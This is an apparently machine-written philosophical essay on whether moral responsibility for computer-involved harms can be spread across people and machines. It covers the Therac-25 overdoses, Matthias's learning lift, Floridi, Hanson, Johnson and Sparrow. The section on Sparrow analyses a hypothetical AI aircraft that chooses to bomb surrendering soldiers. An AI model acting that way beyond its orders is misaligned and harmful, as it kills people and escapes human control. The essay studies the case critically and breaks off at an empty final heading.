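# Can moral responsibility be distributed across networks of people and machines?

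## Why is it hard to say who is responsible when computers take part?

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fair to praise or blame her for it, or to ask her to answer for it. Most thinking about responsibility starts from one person who does one thing with a clear result. Harms that involve computers are rarely that simple. Programmers, managers, suppliers and users each contribute a part, often far from one another and from the person they harm, and a machine carries out the last step. Some philosophers assign responsibility only to individual people, some (Luciano Floridi and F. Allan Hanson among them) extend it across the network of people and machines, and some conclude that no one is responsible for certain harms. The dispute arises from two problems, Helen Nissenbaum's "many hands" and Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap".

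### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a tiger escapes from a circus and mauls a passer-by. The keeper who shut it in a cage with a faulty lock has causal responsibility because he helped to bring about the outcome, whether or not he deserves blame. The manager who knew about the lock and put off the repair is more likely to be blameworthy. Accountability is the obligation to explain the outcome to others and answer for it, and it may fall on a director who never went near the cage. Whoever has the job of checking the locks tonight has forward-looking responsibility, a duty to make sure that something happens or does not happen. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. For dangerous animals it is usually strict liability, which does not depend on proof of intention or negligence, so the circus pays even if it took every precaution.

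Helen Nissenbaum's *Computing and Accountability* (1994) uses a circus tiger as an example of strict liability. Its example of accountability is a boy who raises his hand when his teacher demands to know who shot a spitball into her ear. He has answered for the act even though nobody knows yet whether he was aiming at her or whether his classmates put him up to it. Nissenbaum developed the article further in 1996, and John Weckert reprinted it in his anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007).

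Most of the difficulty is in deciding who is blameworthy, which usually requires that a person had control over what happened and knew what might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds freedom to choose, which fits easily under control. Blame doesn't require intent. When Robert Morris released his Internet Worm, a bug made it do far more damage than he had meant, and few people excused him for that reason. According to Nissenbaum, a person is at fault if he skips a precaution that any reasonable person would have taken. But what counts as reasonable changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Batya Friedman doubted whether such a programmer was negligent at all, at a time when computer worms were new.

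### The Therac-25 and the four barriers

Nissenbaum worried that people were starting to treat harms from computers like bad weather, feeling sympathy for the victims but holding nobody responsible. Her main case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times stronger, and a part on a rotating turntable had to sit in the beam to spread and weaken it. If that part was out of place, the patient could receive an enormous dose. The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against unsafe operation, but AECL left much of this protection to software in the Therac-25.

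Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, and the overdoses contributed to three deaths. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events. The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated her dose at 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread the beam, and its engineers told him it could not. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine kept shutting down and displaying "no dose", so the operator restarted it four times, which was normal practice. AECL suspected a faulty microswitch, changed the design and claimed that safety had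 improved by at least five orders of magnitude, though it had never reproduced the fault. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although by then it had modified the machine because of Hamilton and the Marietta patient had sued. A software fault came to light only in April 1986, after the second overdose at a hospital in Tyler, Texas.

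Nissenbaum counts designers, safety engineers, programmers, machinists, executives, hospital administrators, physicians, physicists and technicians among the causes of the Therac-25 radiation overdoses. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people each contributed a part. The people closest to the injury are often not the ones who made the bad decisions. The technicians pressed the keys, but some of the error messages they saw consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator had learned in training that the safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. A single programmer had developed the software over several years, reusing routines from an older model. The 1983 safety analysis by AECL, the manufacturer, left out programming errors and gave no justification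 for putting the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

Leveson and Turner said they did not wish to criticise the manufacturer or anyone else, and warned that it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause. Nissenbaum thought this conceded too much, because someone may be to blame even when it is hard to tell who. She saw their findings on poor testing and slow corporate response as an excellent place to start looking. She seems right, and the warning about single causes doesn't count against her, since several people can be at fault for an accident with many causes.

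The second barrier is the attitude that bugs are inevitable in any large program, which makes an error look like a natural hazard that nobody has to answer for. Nissenbaum contrasts the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which collapsed although its builders had followed the best knowledge of their day, with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched despite known limitations in its seals. Treating every bug like the bridge collapse hides the cases that are more like the shuttle launch. Perhaps no programmer could have avoided every bug in the Therac-25, but it resembled the shuttle in at least one way. Somebody decided to do without the hardware interlocks that had kept related faults in the Therac-20's software from injuring anyone.

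Nissenbaum's third barrier, the computer as scapegoat, fits the Therac-25 case less neatly, because the staff mostly made the opposite mistake and trusted the machine over the patient. Her examples are bank clerks who blame the computer for a mistake, and programs that take over decisions from loan advisers and doctors. A computer in such a job is the nearest cause of the harm, and people readily credit it with intentions, so they are tempted to blame it and look no further. She points out that nobody excuses a murderer because the bullet did the killing. Her underlying point still applies to the Therac-25, though. People stop looking for other explanations once they have one, as AECL did when it blamed the microswitch.

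The fourth reason is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed strong property rights while using their licences to disclaim responsibility for defects. Apple disclaimed responsibility even for damage it had been warned about. AECL claimed proprietary rights in the Therac-25's software design. When lawyers in one lawsuit asked about the programmer's training and experience, none of the AECL employees they questioned could tell them anything, and the parties settled before the programmer testified. The Marietta case also ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on who was liable.

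For Nissenbaum, payment would not have settled who was accountable anyway. Several parties can split the cost of compensation, and once one of them has paid the victim, the others owe the victim nothing. But when several people are collectively responsible, she holds each of them fully accountable.

### What machine learning changed

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to the four barriers and found that all four remain and most have grown (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). In machine learning, one group may choose the data and define the task, another picks the type of model, others train and compare versions, and yet others monitor the result. Many start from a model that a large company has already trained for general use, such as the language model BERT, which is itself the work of many people. The paper still treats tracing a harm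 through all these contributions as a solvable technical problem.

The excuse of blaming bugs has changed more since the 1990s. Calling an error a bug might then have been just a way to avoid blame, but a statistical system makes errors even when it works as intended. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate. If it misses a tumour, the developers can call that a bug or, if nobody accepts this, make the error rate a scapegoat by saying that the system is performing within its specification. Cooper and colleagues respond that people chose to accept the rate and can be held accountable for that choice. They also describe human users as a new scapegoat, citing the way blame shifted to drivers after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

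The other change is in what accountability means. In 1994 it meant that a blameworthy person steps forward. The 2022 paper treats that as insufficient and adds the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability also needs a "forum", a body with the standing to demand an explanation and impose consequences.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Nissenbaum advised assuming that someone is accountable until a careful investigation shows otherwise. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that, for one class of machines, the investigation will find no one accountable. A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and no person had enough control or foresight to be justly held responsible.

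1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator, because it specifies what the machine will do. The operator answers for what happens within the specification, and the maker for departures from it.
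3. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so the maker cannot predict what it will do and no manual can tell the operator.
4. People will use such machines anyway, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
5. So some harms will occur for which no one can justly be blamed.

The manual in premise 2 can be an unwritten, common understanding of a product. If a man burns his house down while using a candle in the ordinary way, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

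The learning lift illustrates premise 3. Matthias describes a ninety-floor tower with sixteen lifts controlled by software that learns by trial and error. During a week-long conference on floor 34, it should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it has to unlearn the habit. It can't do either without trying things that turn out badly, so errors are part of how it works and not a sign of a defect. Suppose a lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable loss. The maker can reply that the lift had altered its own parameters since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. The maker may even have a mathematical proof that average waiting times will eventually reach the optimum, but the proof doesn't predict individual waits. The operator couldn't have prevented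 the wait either, because no person can supervise sixteen lifts in real time.

Matthias makes two concessions in footnotes. First, the maker might be responsible for selling this type of lift if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He treats this as a separate point because it concerns the sale and does not explain the particular failure. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Second, he grants that the errors are statistically predictable. One might know, for example, that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. But he says that a statistic does not guarantee that a lift won't err, so it does not help decide who is responsible when one does.

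The second answer is weaker because it ties blame to foreseeing the particular failure, which is a strict reading of the knowledge condition. Morris could hardly have predicted which computers his worm would disable, and that did not excuse him. Cooper and colleagues treat the same sort of number as a decision that somebody made. The argument also depends heavily on premise 4, because if a safer machine would do, whoever chose the learning one has to answer for that choice. Matthias's case for the premise is plausible for a vehicle on Mars, which has to steer around obstacles while radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. It is less plausible for lifts, where a fixed program may only mean a longer wait.

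### Do current AI agents fall into the gap?

Many current AI agents, programs that use a trained model to carry out tasks with little supervision, do not learn as the lift does. Their parameters, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while people use them. Matthias noted that nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, but its makers can probe it with test cases once training is over. If a system keeps learning while in use, even this indirect check is incomplete, because what it has stored keeps changing. Makers can test an agent with fixed parameters in this way, and investigators can run the same model again after an accident.

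So premise 3 does not carry over as it stands, but some of Matthias's other grounds do. He stressed that a machine's surroundings shape its behaviour, and an agent with fixed parameters still meets instructions and web pages that no tester tried. If it keeps notes between tasks, those notes can also change what it does later. Matthias also observed that software agents act out of sight of their creators, who may hear of a fault only much later, and that some machines work too fast for a person to supervise. The maker of an agent may therefore be unable to foresee a particular harmful act. But the maker could still have found out more than the maker of the lift could, and it looks negligent if it skipped tests it could reasonably have run. Any remaining responsibility gap concerns behaviour that testing cannot cover, and there is probably a good deal of that for an agent with open-ended tasks.

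If the maker was negligent, the case is one of many hands rather than a responsibility gap, and the difference affects whether an inquiry can help. After the Therac-25 overdoses there were nine groups of people to question, and better records and a more determined inquiry would have helped to sort out who was at fault. If Matthias is right about the lift, everyone involved has a good excuse, and no inquiry will find anyone responsible.

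## Can responsibility belong to a network of people and machines?

If everyone involved in a harm has a good excuse, one option is to accept that nobody is responsible. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and F. Allan Hanson, an anthropologist, both proposed alternatives. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, holds every agent that helped cause the harm fully responsible by default, whatever it intended. Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the skin bag*, assigns responsibility to the whole combination of people and things that performed the action.

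### Harm from harmless acts

Some outcomes are good or bad even though none of the individual acts that produced them was. Floridi calls such an outcome a distributed moral action. Most of the examples in an earlier paper, *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012), have good outcomes. The Co-operative Bank in Britain offered credit cards linked to charities, and paid the charity £15 for each new account, £2.50 more if the customer used the card within six months, and 25p for every £100 spent. Buying groceries with the card is hardly worth praising, but the Oxfam cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. It's an odd example, since somebody at the bank designed the scheme to raise money for charity and can take some credit for it. Overgrazing is a better example. Each herder puts one more cow on the common pasture, which does no noticeable damage, but the extra cows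 together ruin it. Floridi explains this with a threshold. Most acts have effects that are too small to matter or that cancel out, and the result becomes good or bad only when enough of them add up.

Ethics tends to overlook these cases, he thinks, because it concentrates on intentions, and intentions do not carry over from an act to its effects. If Alice means to do *a*, and *a* causes *b*, it doesn't follow that she means to cause *b*. The same is true when several people contribute:

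- Alice means to cause *a*, and Bob means to cause *b*.
- Together, *a* and *b* cause *C*.
- It does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*.

So if people are responsible only for what they intend, nobody is responsible for *C*. Floridi accepts this reasoning but rejects the assumption about intention. He prefers to start from the "patient", whoever or whatever the action affects, and ask whether it ends up better or worse off. We can answer that question without knowing what anyone intended.

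The gap he describes is smaller than he suggests, because people already blame one another for unintended harm, as they blamed Robert Morris for his worm. A herder who can see the grass thinning can be blamed in much the same way. That leaves only joint harm that nobody involved could reasonably have foreseen.

### Responsible by default

Floridi's solution is faultless responsibility, a procedure with five steps:

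1. Identify the outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold every agent in that network fully and equally responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome by changing how the agents behave, for example through laws, codes of conduct or incentives.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent can escape the default in step 3 by showing that it had no part in the interactions that led to the outcome, but not by showing that it meant well or took care. Floridi draws inspiration from strict liability here but doesn't use it as a template. If three agents caused the harm, each is responsible for all of it.

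Floridi also leaves the responsibility with the agents, as "theirs" rather than the network's ("its"). He says he does not want to shift it to the network in the way the law holds a company liable for what its employees do.

Floridi's idea of working backwards from the harm comes from neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by links of different strengths. When such a program gives a wrong answer during training, a method called back propagation calculates how much each link contributed to the error and adjusts that link accordingly. Floridi pictures a society as a network of this kind, with responsibility flowing back from the outcome to everyone who produced it. But the comparison doesn't support giving everyone an equal share of responsibility, because back propagation works by changing some links a lot and others hardly at all.

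An agent, for this purpose, is anything that regulates its own actions to a significant extent, interacts with other agents and its surroundings, and can change the rules it follows by learning from those interactions. Most people qualify, and so do some programs and some teams of people and programs. An agent doesn't need consciousness or free will. Floridi and Sanders (2004) had defended very similar criteria in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* under the name "mind-less morality", but there they separated agency from responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compared such agents to dogs, which can save a life in a search and rescue or wreck a sofa, and which people train or punish without thinking them morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders called such agents accountable, though "open to correction" would be closer, since a dog can't explain its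 actions. By 2016 Floridi was willing to place full responsibility on any agent that met the three conditions, including artificial ones.

The repetition in step 5 may be unnecessary if people know the rule beforehand. Floridi borrows the idea of common knowledge from logic. A group has common knowledge of a rule when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create this knowledge. Anyone who knows that the whole group will answer for the outcome has a reason to hold back and to restrain the others.

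### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the rule with two decisions of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. By Floridi's account, the court ruled in 1948 that when a third joins a pair, each of the three is entirely responsible, not just the newcomer, because any of them could easily put the situation right. The other decision, from 1931, concerned the river Merwede, where up to three boats could moor next to one another outside the harbours. When a fourth tied up alongside three others, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to put things right.

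In both cases, the arrangement is lawful until one more cyclist or boat arrives, and every one of them is needed to make it unlawful. So causal involvement can't explain why the court treated the cyclists and the boats differently. How easily each could put things right can explain it, because a cyclist only has to brake, while the crew of a boat on the inside presumably can't leave until the boats outside it have moved.

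This is awkward for the theory. The three boats could not show that they had no part in the outcome, which is the way out that Floridi's procedure offers. They got off because they had little control over it, and control is one of the ordinary conditions of blame. Floridi more or less accepts this when he suggests that responsibility could vary with each agent's ability to avoid the outcome. He imagines two cyclists, chained together and on their way to a locksmith, when a third rides up beside them. It would be harsh to fine the chained pair. But once control decides who is responsible, the rule starts to look like ordinary responsibility with the burden of proof reversed, where people answer for an outcome unless they can show that they could not have avoided it.

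The three cyclists are not faultless either, because the rule is public and someone who stays in a row of three when she could drop back is breaking it.

### A mistake by Wikipedia's bots

Floridi mentions Wikipedia's bots as a case that mixes people and machines, but leaves it for another article. Bots are programs that edit pages automatically, and they made about 15% of all edits on Wikipedia in 2014. Wikipedia approves them, and human users program them and can switch them off, but they make some decisions without human intervention.

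Suppose one bot removes middle initials from names, following a style rule, and another links names in lists to the matching biographies. A list of convicted fraudsters includes a John R. Smith. The first bot shortens the entry to "John Smith", and the second links it to the biography of a different John Smith. Each edit is fine by itself, but together they identify an innocent man as a fraudster.

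In step 1, the outcome is the false link. The network in step 2 contains the two bots, the people who wrote them, the people who approved them, and perhaps the editors who wrote the style rule and the list. In step 3, each of these agents becomes fully responsible. In step 4, somebody removes the link. Then the programmers make the linking bot check dates of birth as well as names, or the approvers start testing new bots alongside existing ones. If another pair of bots produces a similar error next month, everyone goes through the steps again.

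This helps, because the programmer who wrote the first bot can't close the matter by proving that it worked as intended, and anyone able to help with a repair has a reason to do so. The approach is harder to apply to the bots themselves. If they follow fixed rules, they don't learn, so they are not agents and only the people are responsible. A bot that learned from the edits people reversed might qualify as an agent. But people could act on its full responsibility only by retraining it or switching it off, as they would with any faulty tool.

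The other problem is deciding where the network ends. An editor who proposed the style rule ten years earlier helped to cause the false link, and so did whoever compiled the list. Floridi says identifying the network is uncontroversial in principle, though it may be difficult or even impossible in practice. The example suggests it is also difficult in principle, because someone has to decide which contributions count. The obvious test is whether the contributor could have foreseen or prevented the harm, but Floridi's rule for assigning responsibility is supposed to work without that test.

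### Does anyone deserve the blame?

Floridi agrees that the rule can reasonably be called unfair, and he gives two answers. The first is that some cases are simply tragic, because people are sometimes responsible for things they could not have prevented. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who holds that having intervened in the world can be enough to make someone responsible, even when the result is bad luck. This answer leaves the unfairness in place. The second is that common knowledge partly makes up for the missing intention, because people know in advance what they will be held responsible for, as Dutch cyclists do.

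That works for cyclists because they know which arrangement to avoid. People who know that a combination is harmful, and join in although they could easily stay out, are at fault in the ordinary way, and no special rule is necessary. If nobody knows which combination is harmful, as with the two bots, nobody can learn from an announcement what to avoid. The announcement might still help a little, because a programmer who will have to answer for whatever happens has a reason to look for problems. But if she looks carefully, finds nothing, and the harm happens anyway, she doesn't deserve blame, even though the rule may have been worth adopting because it made her look.

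Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, notes in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014) that some philosophers justify blame by what a person deserves and others by its effect on future behaviour. Floridi isn't entirely consistent about which he means. He says that an agent that causes an outcome is "morally answerable" for it, which he explains as being open to blame or praise. Later he says that the point is to prevent evil and foster good, not to blame or punish. Prevention is much easier to defend. On that reading, the rule assigns accountability and forward-looking responsibility but does not show that anyone is blameworthy.

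Another objection is that the rule is unrealistic. Floridi replies that people already do something cruder when they blame chief executives and generals for mistakes they knew nothing about. But a general took the job knowing that it carried this kind of blame, and has the authority to change what soldiers do. The volunteer who proposed a style rule did not knowingly take on such blame and has no comparable authority over others.

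The rule has a drawback even as a means of prevention, because careful people will do most of the adjusting. Some cyclists will never ride in pairs, to be safe, and a reckless third rider can force a prudent one to leave. In the extreme case, nobody would use a common pasture, for fear that using it once would make them fully responsible for ruining it. Floridi proposes to hold reckless people individually responsible as well, to let the others put pressure on them, and to design incentives for taking reasonable risks, much as insurance does in business. He also admits that a young employee suffers more for defying the boss than a successful executive does. His proposals are sensible, but several bring back the differences between contributors that step 3 ignored. Wikipedia would probably need these measures badly, since a volunteer who dislikes the terms can just stop contributing.

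### Hanson's extended agency

Hanson begins with Eurotransplant, which allocates donated organs in several European countries. Its computer system ranks patients by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance among the countries. Hanson asks whether responsibility for the ranking lies only with the programmers and users or also with the databases, hardware and software.

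Hanson's answer depends on who or what performs an action. He says that when a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the student, the database and the software do it together, because none of them could do it alone. He calls such a combination an extended agency, which forms for a particular task and dissolves afterwards. Most people would say that the student looked up the book, but the idea that only individuals act is fairly recent and mostly Western, he argues, and people elsewhere have attributed actions to clans, spirits and parts of the body.

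From there he argues for joint responsibility, the view that moral responsibility belongs to the extended agency as a whole. In his main example, two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car.

1. Moral responsibility for a deed lies with whatever carried it out.
2. The killing needed both conspirators and the car, so all three together carried it out.
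3. Nobody can be responsible for running the victim down unless it actually happened.
4. So the responsibility lies with the two people and the car together, and not with any part of that whole.

Hanson agrees that responsibility requires both awareness and freedom, and that only the conspirators knew what they were doing and were free to do otherwise. He does not claim that the car is responsible by itself. But he argues that awareness and freedom are not enough, because the deed must also have been done, and that required the car.

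Premise 3 is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A killing has to happen before anyone can be responsible for it, but that doesn't mean everything the killing required shares the responsibility. The killing also required the victim, who took an active part by running into the street. By the same reasoning, he would belong to the agency that is responsible for his murder. Hanson does allow some contributors to be left out, such as gravity, because it is always there, and the make of the car, because it hardly matters. Neither reason applies to the victim. The obvious reason to leave him out is that he didn't plan or choose the killing, and that reason excludes the car as well.

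### Giere's objection

A year earlier, Hanson (2008) had made a simpler version of the case in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, which treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. The philosopher Ronald Giere (2008) replied in the same journal issue with *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*. He argued that an object may be causally necessary to an outcome without being morally responsible for it, and that judging morality by consequences does not by itself change this.

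Giere's objection still applies to Hanson's 2009 version, though not as literally worded. Hanson no longer holds the car responsible, only the whole, which includes two people who meet the usual conditions for responsibility. But Hanson's only reason for including the car is still that the killing could not have happened without it.

Hanson tries to show that merely causal and moral responsibility can't always be kept apart. When two people use a rope to rescue a toddler from a well, it is easy to say what the rope did, but much harder to say what software did if it changes by itself. He describes Tierra, a simulation of evolution that started from a digital creature of 80 instructions. With no further human input, it produced smaller creatures, then parasites, then hosts immune to the parasites, and then parasites that got past the immunity. The programmer could not predict any of this.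 Hanson says that if Eurotransplant's system learned in a similar way, eventually nobody could tell which part did what, and the only option would be to hold the whole responsible. He adds that people already treat human beings this way, because nobody separates the contributions of genes, childhood and impulse before blaming someone.

The comparison with a person is clever, but people have a better reason for blaming a whole person than the difficulty of separating what each part of her contributed. She can understand the complaint, reply to it and behave differently. The combination of Eurotransplant's staff and computers can do this only through its staff. If no one can tell what the software contributed, that is a good excuse for some of the people involved, or a reason to ask why they used software they couldn't understand, but it doesn't make the software part of what deserves blame.

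Hanson's best example is probably the woman who learns to ride a bicycle, then to drive a car, and later becomes president with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibilities grow enormously, although she remains the same careful person. Hanson thinks this shows three different subjects: woman-with-bicycle, woman-with-car and woman-with-missiles. A simpler explanation is that one woman can do more damage each time, and knows it, so she has more to be careful about. Hanson is right that nobody can describe her duties without mentioning what she controls.

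He also suggests that when courts suspend driving licences or parents take away toys, the punishment targets the relationship between driver and car, or child and toy. That may be right, but the driver and the child are the only ones who mind the punishment.

### Things that shape what people do

Other philosophers agree with Hanson that things matter in ethics, but not all of them draw his conclusion. In Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, actions come from networks of people and things, and singling out one member as the one who acted is a choice of emphasis. For example, a police officer and a speed bump can enforce the same speed limit. Peter-Paul Verbeek rejects Latour's equal treatment of people and things but keeps the idea that they shape actions together. In *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, he works within postphenomenology, a school that studies how technologies affect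 what people perceive and do. His example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which can show signs of a serious condition before birth and so present parents with a decision about abortion that they might never have faced. The scanner changes which decisions parents face, but the parents still make them. Neither example gives any reason to blame a machine.

Brey offers a middle position that fits these examples well. He calls anything that helps determine a moral outcome a "moral factor", whether it is a person, a dashboard light or an organisation. A speed bump is an intentional factor in safe driving because an engineer put it there for that purpose, while a pothole that happens to slow cars down is an accidental one. To judge whether a camera system protects privacy, one would examine the software, the operators, their rules and the room where they watch the screens, and then change whichever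 part would help most. In Brey's account, only human beings bear responsibility for the result. This keeps nearly everything useful in Hanson's account, and the murder victim can be a factor in the murder without sharing responsibility for it.

Group responsibility is easier to defend when the group consists only of people. *Socializing Responsibility* (2018) argues that several individuals or an institution can together form an agent responsible for its actions. Hanson also relies on the comparison with companies. But a company has meetings and procedures through which it can consider a complaint and change its policy, while two rescuers with a rope can do this only through their own individual judgment.

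Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel approach the question through social relations. For Coeckelbergh, being responsible includes being able to answer to the people one's actions affect, who may ask for reasons. A patient who drops down Eurotransplant's list could ask her doctor why, and a doctor who relies on software that nobody can explain has no proper answer. Gunkel holds that who or what counts as responsible is for society to decide, and is not a fact about the insides of a machine. Societies have made similar decisions in law by treating companies as persons. But such decisions can be good or bad. If a society declared Eurotransplant's computer responsible for the list, the patient would still need somebody to explain it to her and correct any mistake.

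## Can the people involved answer for what a learning machine does?

Spreading responsibility across a network is unnecessary if the people in it can already answer for what their machines do. Deborah Johnson thought they could. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argued that a computer is a moral entity, a thing that makes a moral difference through its design and use. She denied that it is a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and bear responsibility for it.

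### Johnson's triad

Johnson takes five conditions from action theory, the branch of philosophy that asks what makes a piece of behaviour an action:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause the movement.
4. The movement has an effect in the world.
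5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can help or harm.

A computer can meet conditions 2 to 5, for example by sending a signal that switches off a life-support machine. Johnson says it fails condition 1 because it has no mental states. Even if we called its internal states mental, she argues, none of them would be an intending to act, because that has to come from freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary, and a gun at hand. John shoots and Jack doesn't. She says the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act.

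Computers are not morally neutral, because designers set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways and users put them to work. Johnson calls designer, artefact and user a triad, and thinks moral evaluation should cover all three. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded when the child stepped on it.

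She treats a learning program in the same way. The program searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm, and learns from each attempt which methods work best. After a while, neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it gets in. Matthias would count that as an excuse. Johnson replies that releasing something whose behaviour one can't foresee is itself risky conduct, and that people should be careful about what they release.

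This is a good reply, but the example makes it look stronger than it is. Someone who releases a program to infect other people's computers does wrong whether or not the program learns. Matthias's lift company, by contrast, installs a useful machine, and taking a risk isn't always wrong. Johnson also accepts that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee, so her reply works only if foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough for responsibility. That seems right, and it was enough to hold Robert Morris responsible for his worm. But then someone has to decide which risks were reasonable, and Johnson offers no test for that.

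Johnson concludes that computers can never be moral agents by themselves, which is more than her argument supports. Some learning systems may be non-deterministic, meaning that earlier causes don't fully settle what they do. She answers that we can't know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters, but that means we can't rule it out either. Her other reason is that people always design and deploy computers, which shows only that people stay involved.

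She also assumes that human freedom is non-deterministic, which she admits makes it somewhat mysterious. Many philosophers disagree. Compatibilists, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), think a person can be responsible for an act even if earlier causes fully explain it. For present-day compatibilists, responsibility depends roughly on whether the person can recognise moral reasons and act on them. By that standard, a machine's status depends on what it can do, so "never" is too strong. Johnson's point about the people still holds, because designers and users have to be careful whatever the machine's status is.

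Johnson comes close to Hanson when she writes that designer, artefact and user "acted as one" in the worm case. Both think that an action performed with a machine belongs to the combination of people and machine. But Hanson also holds the combination morally responsible, while Johnson attributes moral agency only to the people and compares the artefact to a prosthetic. She therefore doesn't have to explain how a car can share responsibility for a murder. Her view still doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the designer and the user, which is the problem of many hands again.

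### Sparrow's war crime

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what some weapons do. In *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), he imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

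- The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
- The commander accepts some risk when she sends the weapon out, as she does with artillery shells that may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose its target. Her orders influence what this weapon does without determining it, so it would be unfair to punish her for its choice.
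- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that others would take seriously. A machine with that capacity would matter as much as a human soldier, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow adds that a war is just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He says we owe our enemies that much respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because either nobody answers for the killing or an officer is punished for something outside her control.

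This argument is weakest in its treatment of the commander. Sparrow agrees that she would be responsible for a weapon that was merely unpredictable, and he thought the weapons of 2007 were still of that kind. Sparrow thinks future weapons would differ because they "could" choose otherwise, in a sense he admits is somewhat mysterious. Johnson reserves a similarly mysterious freedom for human beings. Sparrow gives the machine enough of this freedom to excuse the commander but not enough to make the machine responsible, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept that it has exactly that much.

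He defends the middle position by comparing the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, as it would be to let a learner driver go out alone. An officer or politician who deploys a robot that is not quite competent to choose targets is negligent in the same way.

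Simpson and Müller think that some harm will be nobody's fault. They use the example of a bridge with a "tolerance level", the reliability it ought to have given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. If the bridge collapses because someone drove an overweight lorry across it, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere. They argue that killings by robots raise the same question of whether the risk was fair to the people who bore it.

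This is a better question than Sparrow's, but it matters who sets the tolerance level. Simpson and Müller want it as strict as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this could leave the decision to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect of them. For a similar reason, courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on professional opinion. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think a commander with enough training and knowledge can be blameworthy if she deliberately sends out an unpredictable system and it unlawfully kills civilians.

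Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every act in a war, but they suggest that a person of high standing could accept a "blank check" of responsibility beforehand. Because the officer volunteered, this answers the complaint that punishing her is unfair. It also gives the relatives someone to question. But promising to take the blame doesn't make her deserve it. If she agreed to a weapon that was too dangerous to use, she would deserve blame for that even without the promise.

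### What campaigners and states have done with the argument

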